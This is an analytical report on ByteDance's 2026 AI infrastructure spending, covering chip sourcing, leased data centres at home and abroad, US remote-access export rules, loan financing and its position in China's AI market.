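Qualcomm's results of 4 November offer some indirect evidence. The company kept its target of $5 billion from data centres in the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). Wheatley (2026) reported in *The chips are down* that Qualcomm's shares fell after the results because revenue and guidance were weak. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, described a deal with Amazon, not the one with ByteDance, as the anchor of the data-centre business.

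The target also limits what the ByteDance chips can cost. If Qualcomm delivered two million of them within that fiscal year and had no other data-centre customer, it could charge at most $2,500 per chip on average. With Amazon as a customer too, the price would have to be lower, unless ByteDance's deliveries are spread over more years. Either way, ByteDance would pay Qualcomm at most about $5 billion by September 2027, much of it after 2026, so the deal can't explain much of the $40 billion gap between the May budget and the $70 billion ceiling.

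Ten chips at $2,500 each would cost $25,000, roughly the price of one H200, and together would provide about the same peak arithmetic throughput. So unless the chips cost much less than $2,500 each, ByteDance is buying them because they are available rather than to save money.

In October, ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from MediaTek, a Taiwanese rival of Qualcomm. ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest ASIC customer after Google, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), but the companies had not finalised the agreement or disclosed a volume. Sunil notes that custom chips aren't automatically exempt from US controls, so MediaTek would face the same limits as Qualcomm. MediaTek expected about $2 billion from AI chips in 2026 and wanted 15% of an $80 billion market, or $12 billion, in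 2027. A customer as large as ByteDance would help it reach that target.

ByteDance likely held talks with MediaTek because it wanted a second source, as it did with Chinese chips, in case Washington stopped an American company from selling to it. It could also have been unhappy with Qualcomm, but that is less likely.

Even a lawful chip needs a packaging substrate, the small board that connects a die to the rest of a server, and substrates had become scarce by September. Supply-chain sources told Digitimes that ByteDance, Huawei and others were competing for them. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, also reports that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. That is half of the May budget for one fairly cheap component, so the figure probably either includes more than substrates or is based on ByteDance making far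 more chips by then.

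## Data centres abroad, owned and leased

ByteDance can rent computing that it can't buy or would rather not build, and most of what it rents doesn't count as capital spending. The May budget therefore probably understates how much computing the company uses. How much it understates this depends mainly on who buys the servers, because they usually cost more than the building that houses them.

### Who records the spending

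| Arrangement | Who buys the building | Who buys the servers | ByteDance's capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | ByteDance | ByteDance | building and servers |
| Leased building | the landlord | ByteDance | servers only |
| Rented servers | the cloud provider or its landlord | the cloud provider | nothing, unless the contract is a finance lease |

A campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, owned by the Chinese data centre landlord VNET, shows how much ByteDance's capital spending can depend on who owns the equipment. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site has 221 megawatts of computing equipment and cost $8.4 billion, with Huawei chips "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". ChinaTalk puts Chinese construction at about $6 billion per gigawatt, which would make the buildings $1.3 billion of that cost and the equipment about $7 billion. If ByteDance owns the equipment,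 more than four-fifths of the campus's cost is ByteDance's capital spending, but if someone else owns it, ByteDance records only rent.

Epoch AI worked from satellite images, the site's cooling equipment and the supply of chips. That is a reasonable way to estimate a site's power capacity, but it can't establish who owns the servers.

ByteDance relies more on leased data centres than its rivals do. Worldwide, the largest cloud companies own the buildings housing over half of their capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's data in TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu use both their own data centres and leased ones, and Huawei builds nearly all of its own, according to Bianews' *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), a Chinese version of a Data Center Dynamics report. ByteDance can therefore probably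 put a larger share of its capital spending into equipment than Huawei can, since less of it has to pay for buildings.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a similar reason for the low capital spending of Chinese technology companies in general. They may rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own, though Carnegie says the question needs more research.

### A fifth of China's data centre capacity

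In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published an estimate that ByteDance occupies a fifth of China's data centre capacity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted capacity building by building across more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 operators. They identified each building's tenants where they could. For leading operators, they also divided up the space using each operator's mix of customers.

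Their total of over 24 gigawatts excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with a delivery date and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced. ByteDance's share is nearly 5 gigawatts, about a third of what SemiAnalysis counts in all of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. ByteDance rents almost all of its share.

The method is sensible, but few outsiders can check the result. Like ByteDance, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. GDS and VNET, the only Chinese landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026, so analysts have no American filings for most of the rest. Everlyn and colleagues also note that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind its figure, so it has an interest in presenting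 the other estimates as poor.

Not all of this space is for AI, either. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* puts AI and high-performance computing at 39% of installed capacity in China. At that share, ByteDance would have almost 2 gigawatts for AI. Its actual share is probably higher, because so much of its business runs on machine learning, but some of the buildings will be used only for ordinary work such as storing Douyin videos.

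Leasing makes sense in this market because it lets ByteDance keep its own money for chips, which are much harder to get than buildings. Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in less than a year, and they compete hard on price because many older data centres are partly empty.

ByteDance's next leases could be far larger. Bianews reports a 500-megawatt agreement with VNET earlier in 2026. It also cites a September report in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance was discussing another 5–6 gigawatts in Ulanqab with local data centre companies. If these talks lead to leases, the landlords would pay for the buildings, which alone would cost $30–36 billion at $6 billion per gigawatt, at least as much as the whole May budget. Rystad Energy counts around 10 gigawatts of projects that companies including ByteDance and Huawei have secured in the area, and the two figures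 may overlap.

ByteDance does build some data centres for itself. It is putting $614 million, about 2% of the May budget, into one in Guangling county, Shanxi province.

SemiAnalysis gives no separate figure for ByteDance's data centres abroad outside its paid database. It expects overseas leasing by all the large Chinese cloud companies to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. ServerNews mistakenly gave 4 gigawatts as the current figure, before the doubling. Neither version includes the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, though these rentals probably matter most for ByteDance's access to Nvidia's best chips.

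### The sites abroad

TrendForce calls ByteDance the "most geographically aggressive" Chinese cloud provider, with operations in eight countries, including the United States, Brazil and Ireland. Alibaba has many more locations (29 cloud regions, with new ones in Brazil, France and the Netherlands), so TrendForce must mean the pace or size of ByteDance's expansion. TrendForce also says ByteDance is expanding through TikTok, which makes it hard to tell how much of the new capacity is for AI.

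| Place | Reported size or cost | Owner or landlord | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | about $25 billion, with no period | a TikTok subsidiary is installing the servers | TikTok, possibly AI |
| Johor, Malaysia | Bridge runs six data centres in Malaysia | Bridge Data Centres | probably both |
| Pecém, Brazil | 300 megawatts, with a larger second phase under consideration | ByteDance is seeking developers for the second phase | customers outside Brazil |
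| Finland, Norway and Ireland | €1 billion for the second Finnish site, within a much larger European programme | Green Mountain in Norway; Hyperco and DayOne are partners in Finland | TikTok |
| Norway, through Nscale | more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips | Nscale | AI |
| Texas | part of Oracle's data centres | Oracle | TikTok in the United States |

In Malaysia, ByteDance is the main tenant of Bridge Data Centres and is also working with DayOne, a Singaporean data centre company. Bridge has two sites in Thailand as well. Earlier in 2026 the investment firm Bain Capital sold its stake in Bridge at a valuation of $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Thailand approves $29bn in projects* (2026). That $5 billion is not part of ByteDance's budget, although ByteDance's rent must account for much of the valuation.

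**Europe.** TikTok has pledged €12 billion across Europe. The second Finnish data centre, in Lahti, is a $1.2 billion project, which The Decoder mentioned alongside the May budget. Even if ByteDance paid for all of it in 2026, it would be only 4% of that budget.

The Brazilian site, at the port of Pecém in the north-eastern state of Ceará, can qualify for tax incentives if it serves customers abroad. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering a second phase larger than the 300 megawatts already under construction, and was looking for developers to build it. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) adds that the company had held preliminary talks about a separate facility for Brazilian customers. At American construction costs of about $10 billion per gigawatt, a developer would spend more than $3 billion on the second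 phase, excluding servers. If the developer owns the building, ByteDance would pay rent for it over many years.

ByteDance's deal with Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, is the clearest known case of leasing for AI. Morales (2026) reported in September, in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, had gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Nscale's Norwegian data centre. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Yet Nscale didn't mention ByteDance in its filings for a US stock market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

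In peak arithmetic performance, 2,000 B200s equal about 4,500 H200s, a little under half of what ByteDance had received in mainland China by mid-August. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). ByteDance's share is unclear, but such contracts usually last several years, so its yearly rent must be small next to a $30 billion budget.

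### Thailand and the $25 billion pledge

Thailand approved its largest TikTok project on 6 May 2026, three days before the South China Morning Post reported the May budget. The whole project is valued at about $25 billion, which equals most of that budget but would not necessarily all be spent in 2026.

The Thailand Board of Investment's *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges* (2026) values a project by TikTok System (Thailand) at 842 billion baht. The company is to install more servers and expand data storage and processing in Bangkok, Samut Prakan and Chachoengsao. The announcement does not include an end date, the capacity in megawatts or who will pay. Thailand's Public Relations Department's *Tiktok to Invest USD 26.3B in Data Infrastructure in Thailand* gives a higher dollar figure for the project than the Board's only because it converts at about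 32 baht to the dollar instead of 33.

TikTok's May project in Thailand is worth more than all the data centre and data hosting projects the country approved from the start of 2025 to March 2026 combined. There were 34 of these, worth 715 billion baht in total, according to Xinhua's *Thailand pushes to fast-track digital infrastructure projects* (2026).

The other data centres approved on the same day help explain what TikTok's $25 billion is for. Skyline, part of the Emirati group DAMAC, plans 200 megawatts for $1.4 billion, and Bridge plans 134 megawatts for $746 million. That is $7 million and $5.6 million per megawatt, about what a building costs without servers. At those prices, $25 billion would pay for around 4 gigawatts, almost as much as ByteDance uses in total in China.

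Most of the $25 billion must therefore be for servers. In Bernstein's breakdown, AI chips, networking, CPUs and storage cost about $20 billion per gigawatt, so $25 billion would equip about 1.25 gigawatts, or less at 2026 memory prices. Ordinary servers for video would cost less per gigawatt.

TikTok's first Thai project was also for servers. In January 2025, the Thailand Board of Investment's *บอร์ดบีโอไอไฟเขียวลงทุน 1.7 แสนล้านบาท เร่งขับเคลื่อน 5 ยุทธศาสตร์ ดึงลงทุนปี 68* (2025) described a 126.8 billion baht plan to install servers and other equipment inside data centres in the same three provinces. The English version, *Thailand BOI Approves Investments Worth A Total of US$5 Billion* (2025), adds that the servers would support affiliated companies and start operating in 2026. This suggests that a TikTok company would buy machines for the rest of the group and put them in buildings it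 may only rent.

A "data hosting" project in Thailand must use at least two certified data centres in the country and invest at least 5 billion baht, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Announces New Investment Incentives for Data Hosting* (2024). In return, the company gets tax exemptions and can import its equipment duty-free. Thailand approves these privileges for an investment that the company proposes, so a company that wants them for every server it might need has a reason to propose a generous total.

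Investors in such projects can also borrow up to three times what they put in. This borrowing affects who bears the risk but not ByteDance's capital spending, because a server that its subsidiary buys with a bank loan counts in full. The total would fall only if another company bought some of the equipment.

The table shows how much the period and the payers matter. The percentages compare each yearly sum with the May budget.

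| Project spread over | ByteDance pays for everything | ByteDance pays for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $25 billion (83%) | $12.5 billion (42%) |
| 3 years | $8.3 billion (28%) | $4.2 billion (14%) |
| 5 years | $5 billion (17%) | $2.5 billion (8%) |
| 10 years | $2.5 billion (8%) | $1.3 billion (4%) |

The top left figure is very unlikely. ByteDance planned to spend about half of its 2025 capital budget abroad, and the same share of the May budget would be only $15 billion for all countries outside China combined. A better guess is that the spending will be spread over five years, as an earlier Thai commitment of $8.8 billion was, according to The Next Web. On that schedule ByteDance would spend about $5 billion in Thailand in a full year, and probably less in 2026, since the approval came in May.

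The Next Web compared the project to Microsoft's annual data centre spending, which shows how easily people confuse a project's total cost with a company's spending in one year. Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion in 2026.

### Restricted chips outside China

US export controls still apply to ByteDance if it moves a data centre to Thailand. Because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, BIS by default refuses a licence for chips above the performance limits, even when the buyer is a subsidiary abroad.

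This makes it harder to explain the Thai project as a way to get Nvidia's chips, as The Next Web does. If TikTok's subsidiary buys the servers, they can't lawfully contain restricted chips without a licence, which the subsidiary is unlikely to get. If another company owns the chips and rents them to ByteDance, much of the $25 billion isn't ByteDance's capital spending. The simplest explanation is that TikTok is buying mostly ordinary servers and chips below the limits. It may also rent restricted chips nearby.

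Until November 2026, ByteDance could avoid US restrictions on the sale of advanced chips by renting them. The rules did not stop a customer from using chips it didn't own through a cloud provider, as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) explains. Nvidia could sell B200s to a British company for a data centre in Norway, and that company could rent them to ByteDance's subsidiary.

Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June to deal with this. The provision IANS describes would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse of their services, but would not ban them from serving Chinese companies.

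The Commerce Department went much further on 16 November with the BIS rule, which took effect three days later. The rule blocks Chinese AI companies and other restricted users from remotely accessing advanced American AI chips, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Bloomberg linked the timing to an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, which had drawn attention to chip exports. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Bloomberg described the rule as interim and said it covers servers as well as chips.

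An interim rule has legal force, but the department can still change it, and political pressure could make it stricter or looser. In September, Senate Democrats were pressing President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping while the two leaders met, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

How the rule treats subsidiaries is crucial for ByteDance. Bloomberg referred to access "from certain countries", the House committee referred to Chinese AI firms, and *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) referred to China's access. A test based only on the user's location might not cover a Singapore company such as Spring. A test based on headquarters would cover it, and would match how BIS already treats chip purchases. It would be odd for BIS to restrict remote access but let a Chinese company avoid the rule by signing the contract in Singapore.

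It also matters what happens to contracts signed before November. The Financial Times reported Nscale's $3 billion of Chinese deals two weeks after the rule was published, and according to AIAIAI.FYI, Tencent "will access" 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. Either the companies expect such deals to survive or they haven't yet worked out what the rule means for them, so the report is not evidence that the deals are lawful.

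### Whether to close the rental route

A model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on chips the company owns. Gottheimer argued for closing the rental route on the grounds that China shouldn't dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". The Norwegian deal supports his argument, because it gave ByteDance the use of B200s, a chip for which BIS would presumably have refused it a licence. If SemiAnalysis is right that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western clouds, renting was also a much larger source of computing than the licensed H200 shipments to the mainland.

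There are decent arguments for leaving the route open. A cloud provider can monitor how much computing a customer uses and cut the customer off, which an exporter can't do once a chip is in Shanghai. The rent pays American and allied companies to build data centres that other customers can use later. Nscale would have been a far smaller business in 2025 without Spring. A customer who loses access also has more reason to buy from Huawei.

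Enforcement is difficult too. A provider has to find out who each customer is acting for, and a determined company can put several firms between itself and the contract. ByteDance used only its own subsidiary, Spring, and outsiders still needed Nscale's filings to learn about the arrangement.

The argument about Huawei is weaker than it looks, at least for the next year or two, because the large Chinese chipmakers already seemed unable to meet ByteDance's needs. ByteDance couldn't quickly replace a big rented cluster with Chinese chips at any price. If BIS enforces the rule, ByteDance will probably have less computing for training, which is what the rule's supporters want. The cost to companies like Nscale is fairly small by comparison, since other customers are queuing for the same chips.

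If ByteDance buys Chinese or Qualcomm chips to replace the Nvidia chips it rented in Norway, it could end up with higher capital spending but less computing power.

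## How ByteDance pays for it

ByteDance earns enough to pay for the May budget without borrowing. The $70 billion ceiling would probably exceed what its business brings in during 2026 by about $20 billion, but banks agreed in September to lend it $29.6 billion. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop ByteDance from spending $70 billion in 2026. The spending would reduce profit mostly in later years, as the equipment depreciates.

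### Profit and cash

Bloomberg named ByteDance's 2025 profit of $50 billion as the main source of the money. That is more than the May budget of $30 billion but $20 billion less than the $70 billion ceiling. The comparison is rough, because a year's profit isn't the same as available cash.

Most of the $21.5–25 billion that ByteDance spent on equipment in 2025 was not deducted from that year's profit, because it will count as depreciation in later years. Much of the $50 billion had therefore probably been spent before 2026 began. Depreciation on older equipment, by contrast, lowers profit without using cash, so a business with many servers brings in more cash than its profit suggests.

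ByteDance's more recent results, for the first half of 2026, give a better idea of the cash available that year. Net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion, while revenue rose by around 30%, according to The Information. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) reports revenue of $120 billion, much of it from TikTok's advertising and e-commerce abroad.

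If ByteDance earns $40 billion in 2026, twice its first-half profit, the business would bring in about $50 billion in cash. The cash figure adds back about $10 billion of depreciation, which reduces profit but uses no cash. That $10 billion is a guess based on equipment spending since 2024 and a five-year life. ByteDance would have $20 billion left after the $30 billion May budget, but would be $20 billion short at the $70 billion ceiling. Heavier spending would reduce profit by increasing depreciation, but the cash coming in would stay about the same.

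This leaves out ByteDance's share buybacks, which use cash without reducing profit. ByteDance may also have to pay suppliers before customers pay it. On the other hand, it probably has large savings after being this profitable for years, though no reliable figure is public.

ByteDance gets a little over 30% of its revenue from abroad, but it planned to spend about half of its 2025 capital budget there. China restricts large transfers of money out of the country, so the company can't easily use profits from Douyin to build a data centre in Brazil. If most of any spending above the May budget goes abroad, which seems likely given the chip shortage in China, ByteDance has a good reason to borrow dollars even if it is very profitable.

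### The disputed profit for 2025

In April 2026, several Chinese outlets reported that ByteDance's net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025. In *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, Lv (2026) applied that fall to the 2024 profit of $33 billion and estimated the 2025 profit at about $9 billion. With that profit, ByteDance would need to borrow or use savings even for the May budget.

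The $9 billion and Bloomberg's $50 billion probably measure different things. Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin, said the lower figure follows International Financial Reporting Standards and includes changes in preferred stock and the cost of options, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*. Li said revenue and profit both grew when those items are excluded.

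Preferred stock can have a large effect on reported profit. Investors in private companies often hold preferred shares that they can convert into ordinary shares or, in some cases, sell back to the company. Accountants may treat such shares as a debt and update its value every year. If investors hold $100 billion of these shares and the company's value rises by 20%, the company records a $20 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid out that money.

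Li works for ByteDance and had a reason to play down the fall, but the arithmetic supports the explanation. Profit would have dropped by about $24 billion, roughly as much as ByteDance's entire capital spending for 2025. Depreciated over five years, that spending would reduce profit by only about $5 billion a year. ByteDance could also have spent more on researchers and rented computing, but these costs would have had to grow enormously to account for the rest, especially while revenue was rising.

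Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) attributed the fall in profit to "aggressive AI spending" in its headline but then reported Li's different explanation. It also said that ByteDance had disclosed the 2025 data, whereas Lv relied on a single source and noted that the company hadn't confirmed the figures. Yang, in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, also cited one unnamed person.

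The $50 billion figure is more useful for judging what ByteDance can afford, because revaluing preferred shares doesn't use cash. But it doesn't fit well with the half-year results. A single-digit percentage fall to $20 billion means ByteDance earned $20–22 billion in the first half of 2025. To reach $50 billion for the year, it would have needed $28–30 billion in the second half.

The research firm Sacra estimates that ByteDance had revenue of $186 billion in 2025, about $91 billion of it in the first half, so revenue barely grew between those two halves. Net profit would have risen from about 23% of revenue in the first half to about 30% in the second, although Li said the operating margin dipped over the same period. Gains on investments could explain the difference, since they raise net profit but not operating profit. More likely, the $50 billion leaves out some costs that the half-year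 figures include. Sacra also estimates a profit of about $50 billion, but may have taken that figure from the same reporting as Bloomberg.

### How the equipment reduces later profits

If ByteDance spent $70 billion on equipment and wrote it off evenly over five years, it would deduct $14 billion from its profit each year. If it spent $30 billion, it would deduct $6 billion a year.

| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation on $30 billion | Yearly depreciation on $70 billion |
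|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 4 years | $7.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| 5 years | $6 billion | $14 billion |
| 6 years | $5 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 7 years | $4.3 billion | $10 billion |

The assumed life of the equipment can affect the yearly expense as much as the size of the budget does. Writing off either $30 billion over three years or $70 billion over seven comes to $10 billion a year. ByteDance's assumption isn't public. A short life makes sense if new chips soon make the old ones too expensive to run, and a longer one if ByteDance can move old chips from training to simpler work. Buildings last much longer than servers, so the actual deduction on a budget that includes them would be somewhat lower than in the table.

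The first year's depreciation charge would also understate the full annual cost. If ByteDance bought the equipment evenly through 2026, it would own each server for half the year on average. With a five-year life, the 2026 charge would be only $7 billion on $70 billion of equipment, or $3 billion on $30 billion. The annual charge would rise to the full $14 billion or $6 billion in 2027.

Depreciation on each year's purchases adds to the charge from earlier years. Spending $70 billion in 2026 and the possible $100 billion in 2027 would create a $34 billion charge in 2028, excluding purchases in other years. Two years of spending at the level of the May budget would create a $12 billion charge. If a company spends the same amount every year, its yearly depreciation eventually equals its yearly spending, so spreading the cost over five years only delays the full effect on profit.

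### The $29.6 billion loan

In June 2026, ByteDance began preliminary talks with banks to borrow about $20 billion outside mainland China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg's sources called it a "new-money" loan, meaning it would add to ByteDance's debt instead of replacing an older loan. They didn't know how the company would use the money.

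The banks offered to lend more than ByteDance had asked for. In a syndicated loan such as this one, many banks each commit to lending part of the total, and the coordinating banks decide how much to accept from each. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan and collected more than $30 billion in commitments. By 3 September, ByteDance had settled on $29.6 billion, Dina reported. That is nearly three times the $10.8 billion it raised from about 20 lenders in 2024.

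The loan runs for three years, and ByteDance can extend it to five. The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, compared with 0.85 for the company's previous offshore loan. SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, measures the cost of borrowing dollars overnight with US government bonds as security, and it changes daily. If SOFR were 3.5%, ByteDance would pay 4.18%, or about $1.2 billion a year on the full amount.

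The drop from 85 to 68 basis points saves ByteDance about $50 million a year, which is trivial for a company of its size. The lower rate matters more as a sign of what the banks thought of ByteDance, since they had probably seen accounts that outsiders haven't. 丁 reports that the rate was among the lowest for comparable loans to Chinese technology companies.

But the banks also had few other places to lend. Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years, according to 丁, so a large and profitable borrower could expect good terms. A bank that gets its money back within five years can lend without believing that the AI spending will pay off, because repayment depends mainly on TikTok and Douyin continuing to sell advertisements.

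The loan's stated use is general corporate purposes, so ByteDance could spend the money on almost anything, including share buybacks, or keep it in reserve. Dina wrote that for ByteDance the phrase "currently means data centres", which is a reasonable guess about where much of the money will go.

The size of the loan is only weak evidence about the 2026 budget. The original $20 billion matches the gap between $50 billion of profit and $70 billion of spending, and ByteDance would hardly need that much new debt for the May budget, so the loan fits with the company preparing to spend more. But the match could easily be a coincidence, and the last $9.6 billion reflects ByteDance's plans less than the banks' eagerness to lend.

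ByteDance hadn't signed the loan when TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) appeared on 4 September. The banks were still confirming their shares, and the company hadn't commented publicly. No report seems to have confirmed a signing by early December, but ByteDance has probably signed it, because banks rarely withdraw so late in arranging a loan.

### The sale of Moonton

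In March 2026 ByteDance also agreed to sell Moonton, a Shanghai games studio known for *Mobile Legends*, to the Saudi company Savvy Games Group for more than $6 billion. That would pay for about a fifth of the $30 billion May budget, or less than a tenth of the $70 billion ceiling. It is a one-time payment that ByteDance receives when the sale closes, which may not have happened yet.

The sale could also inflate 2026 profits. If ByteDance sells Moonton for more than its value in ByteDance's accounts, the difference counts as profit. If the deal had closed by the end of June, part of the $20 billion for the first half might have come from the sale rather than from ByteDance's ordinary business.

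丁 describes the sale as part of ByteDance's retreat from side businesses to concentrate on AI. The car website Dongchedi, an earlier example, separated from ByteDance in 2023 and raised about $600 million a year later. But that money went to Dongchedi, so it didn't help pay for ByteDance's servers.

### Whether the spending is already hurting profit

ByteDance earned $20 billion in the first half of the year and its revenue grew by around 30%, which suggests it can easily afford to invest. But profit did not grow along with revenue, which suggests that AI spending is already reducing it.

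Some evidence supports the second view. ByteDance kept about 17% of its revenue as profit in the first half of 2026, compared with 22–24% a year earlier. At the earlier margin, it would have earned $26–29 billion, or $6–9 billion more than it did.

Depreciation explains only part of that. If assets are depreciated over five years and 2026 spending ran at the pace of the May budget, depreciation would have been about $2.6 billion higher than a year earlier. At a steady pace of $70 billion a year, the increase would have been about $3.6 billion. The rest must have come from other costs, many of which could also be for AI, such as salaries, electricity and rented computing. Lv's source mentioned the costs of computing and of keeping talented staff.

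Some of the pressure on ByteDance's finances is unrelated to AI. Yang reported that ByteDance had warned shareholders of extra compliance costs abroad, along with another increase in technology investment. The Standard also predicted that a new data security joint venture in the United States would reduce the profit margin in the short term. Without proper public accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much each of these cost.

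Like ByteDance, Meta pays for its AI mainly with advertising revenue. Its 2025 profit was about $60 billion, or about $79 billion with depreciation added back, which was somewhat more than its capital spending that year. It still sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, some of which aren't due for 40 years. ByteDance would be in a more comfortable position than Meta was if it kept to its May budget. If it spent the full $70 billion, it would depend more on lenders and would have to repay or refinance its loan by about 2031 at the latest.

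ByteDance can pay for either 2026 plan and would still make a large profit after the first year's depreciation. The possible spending of $100 billion in 2027 would be harder to pay for. If the business still brought in about $50 billion in cash, ByteDance would need another $50 billion, and the $10 billion or so left over from the loan would cover only about a fifth of that. Depreciation on both years' equipment would also reduce profit in 2028, unless AI revenue had grown enough to offset it.

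ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems willing to accept lower profits for a while. He said the company should be willing to give up some short-term gains for long-term goals, according to 丁. Because ByteDance is private, it doesn't have to justify a weak quarter to stock market investors. No third-quarter results seem to have come out by early December, so it is unclear whether profit kept falling after June.

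## What the spending is meant to win in China and abroad

Bloomberg reported on 27 May that ByteDance wants the extra spending to help it lead the AI market in China and challenge the biggest American companies abroad. ByteDance hasn't confirmed either aim. By some measures, it is already close to leading in China. Abroad, it competes well with American companies for advertising and shopping, but its cloud business is tiny next to Amazon's or Microsoft's.

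### What leading in China could mean

ByteDance has the most users and probably processes the most tokens. It leads in sales of AI services only under one definition of the market, and its language models are not the best in China.

The table compares ByteDance with three rivals. Alibaba makes the Qianwen chatbot and the Qwen models behind it, Tencent makes the Yuanbao chatbot, and DeepSeek is a smaller company known for cheap models that anyone can download. The user counts are from the research firm QuestMobile, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026) and 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). The market shares are estimates by another research firm, IDC, as reported in AIX财经's *一份报告、两个第一，阿里云和火山引擎在争什么？* (2026) and 证券时报's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元*.

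| Measure | ByteDance | Alibaba | Tencent | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the chatbot app, first half of 2026 | 382 million | 167 million | below 130 million | 130 million |
| Uses per user, September 2026 | 72.0 | under 20 | 38.7 | 65.9 |
| Monthly users of office AI, October 2026 | 19.3 million | 46.7 million | 36.7 million | not listed |
| Share of model-service revenue, first half of 2026 | 45.1% | 25.2% | not in the top three | not in the top three |
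| Share of language-model services only, first half of 2026 | 10.2% | 46.6% | not in the top five | not in the top five |
| Share of AI cloud revenue, 2025 | 14.7% | 29.7% | not in the top four | not in the top four |

**Users.** Doubao's app has more users than Qianwen's and DeepSeek's combined. Including visitors to its website, Doubao had 528 million users in June, according to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026). Alibaba is a little stronger than the table suggests because it owns both Qianwen and Quark, a search and study app with about 200 million users. Many people probably use both apps, though.

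Doubao is weaker on time spent per user. In September the average user spent 132.5 minutes in Doubao, compared with 136.7 in DeepSeek. Doubao's figure had fallen 7.8% since June, while DeepSeek's had risen 9.5%. New, less interested users could explain the fall, since they lower the average even if existing users don't cut back. Doubao has nearly three times as many users as DeepSeek, so users still spend far more total time in it.

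ByteDance was late to office AI, which matters because companies pay for it. It launched Doubao Work, an agent that carries out office tasks, only on 25 August. The lead in this market changes quickly. 李 (2026) reported in *3大巨头、19款应用，争抢AI时代的第一张船票* on 21 October that Tencent was first in office agents, but Alibaba led in QuestMobile's figures for the whole of October.

Doubao's models handled more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, over ten times as many as a year earlier, according to a figure from Volcano Engine president Tan Dai in 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). China's total use passed 500 trillion a day in the same month, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). If both counts work the same way, ByteDance handled a little over a third of the total. Recent daily totals for Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are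 hard to find, so ByteDance's lead in token use is likely but not certain.

Most of those tokens probably come from ByteDance's own apps. IDC counted 2,857.9 trillion tokens in the whole Chinese market for model services in the first half of 2026, or about 16 trillion a day. Even if ByteDance had sold all of them, they would be less than a tenth of its 180 trillion a day. June was busier than the average month, which skews the comparison a bit, but that can't account for such a large gap.

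On 29 October Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud each announced that it was number one, citing the same IDC study. A model service lets a company use a model over the internet and pay for the tokens. Volcano Engine took 45.1% of all model-service revenue, but most of that came from models that make video, images or sound. AIX财经 estimated that language models brought in only about 510 million of Volcano Engine's 4.79 billion yuan. Alibaba earned about 87% of its model-service revenue from language models.

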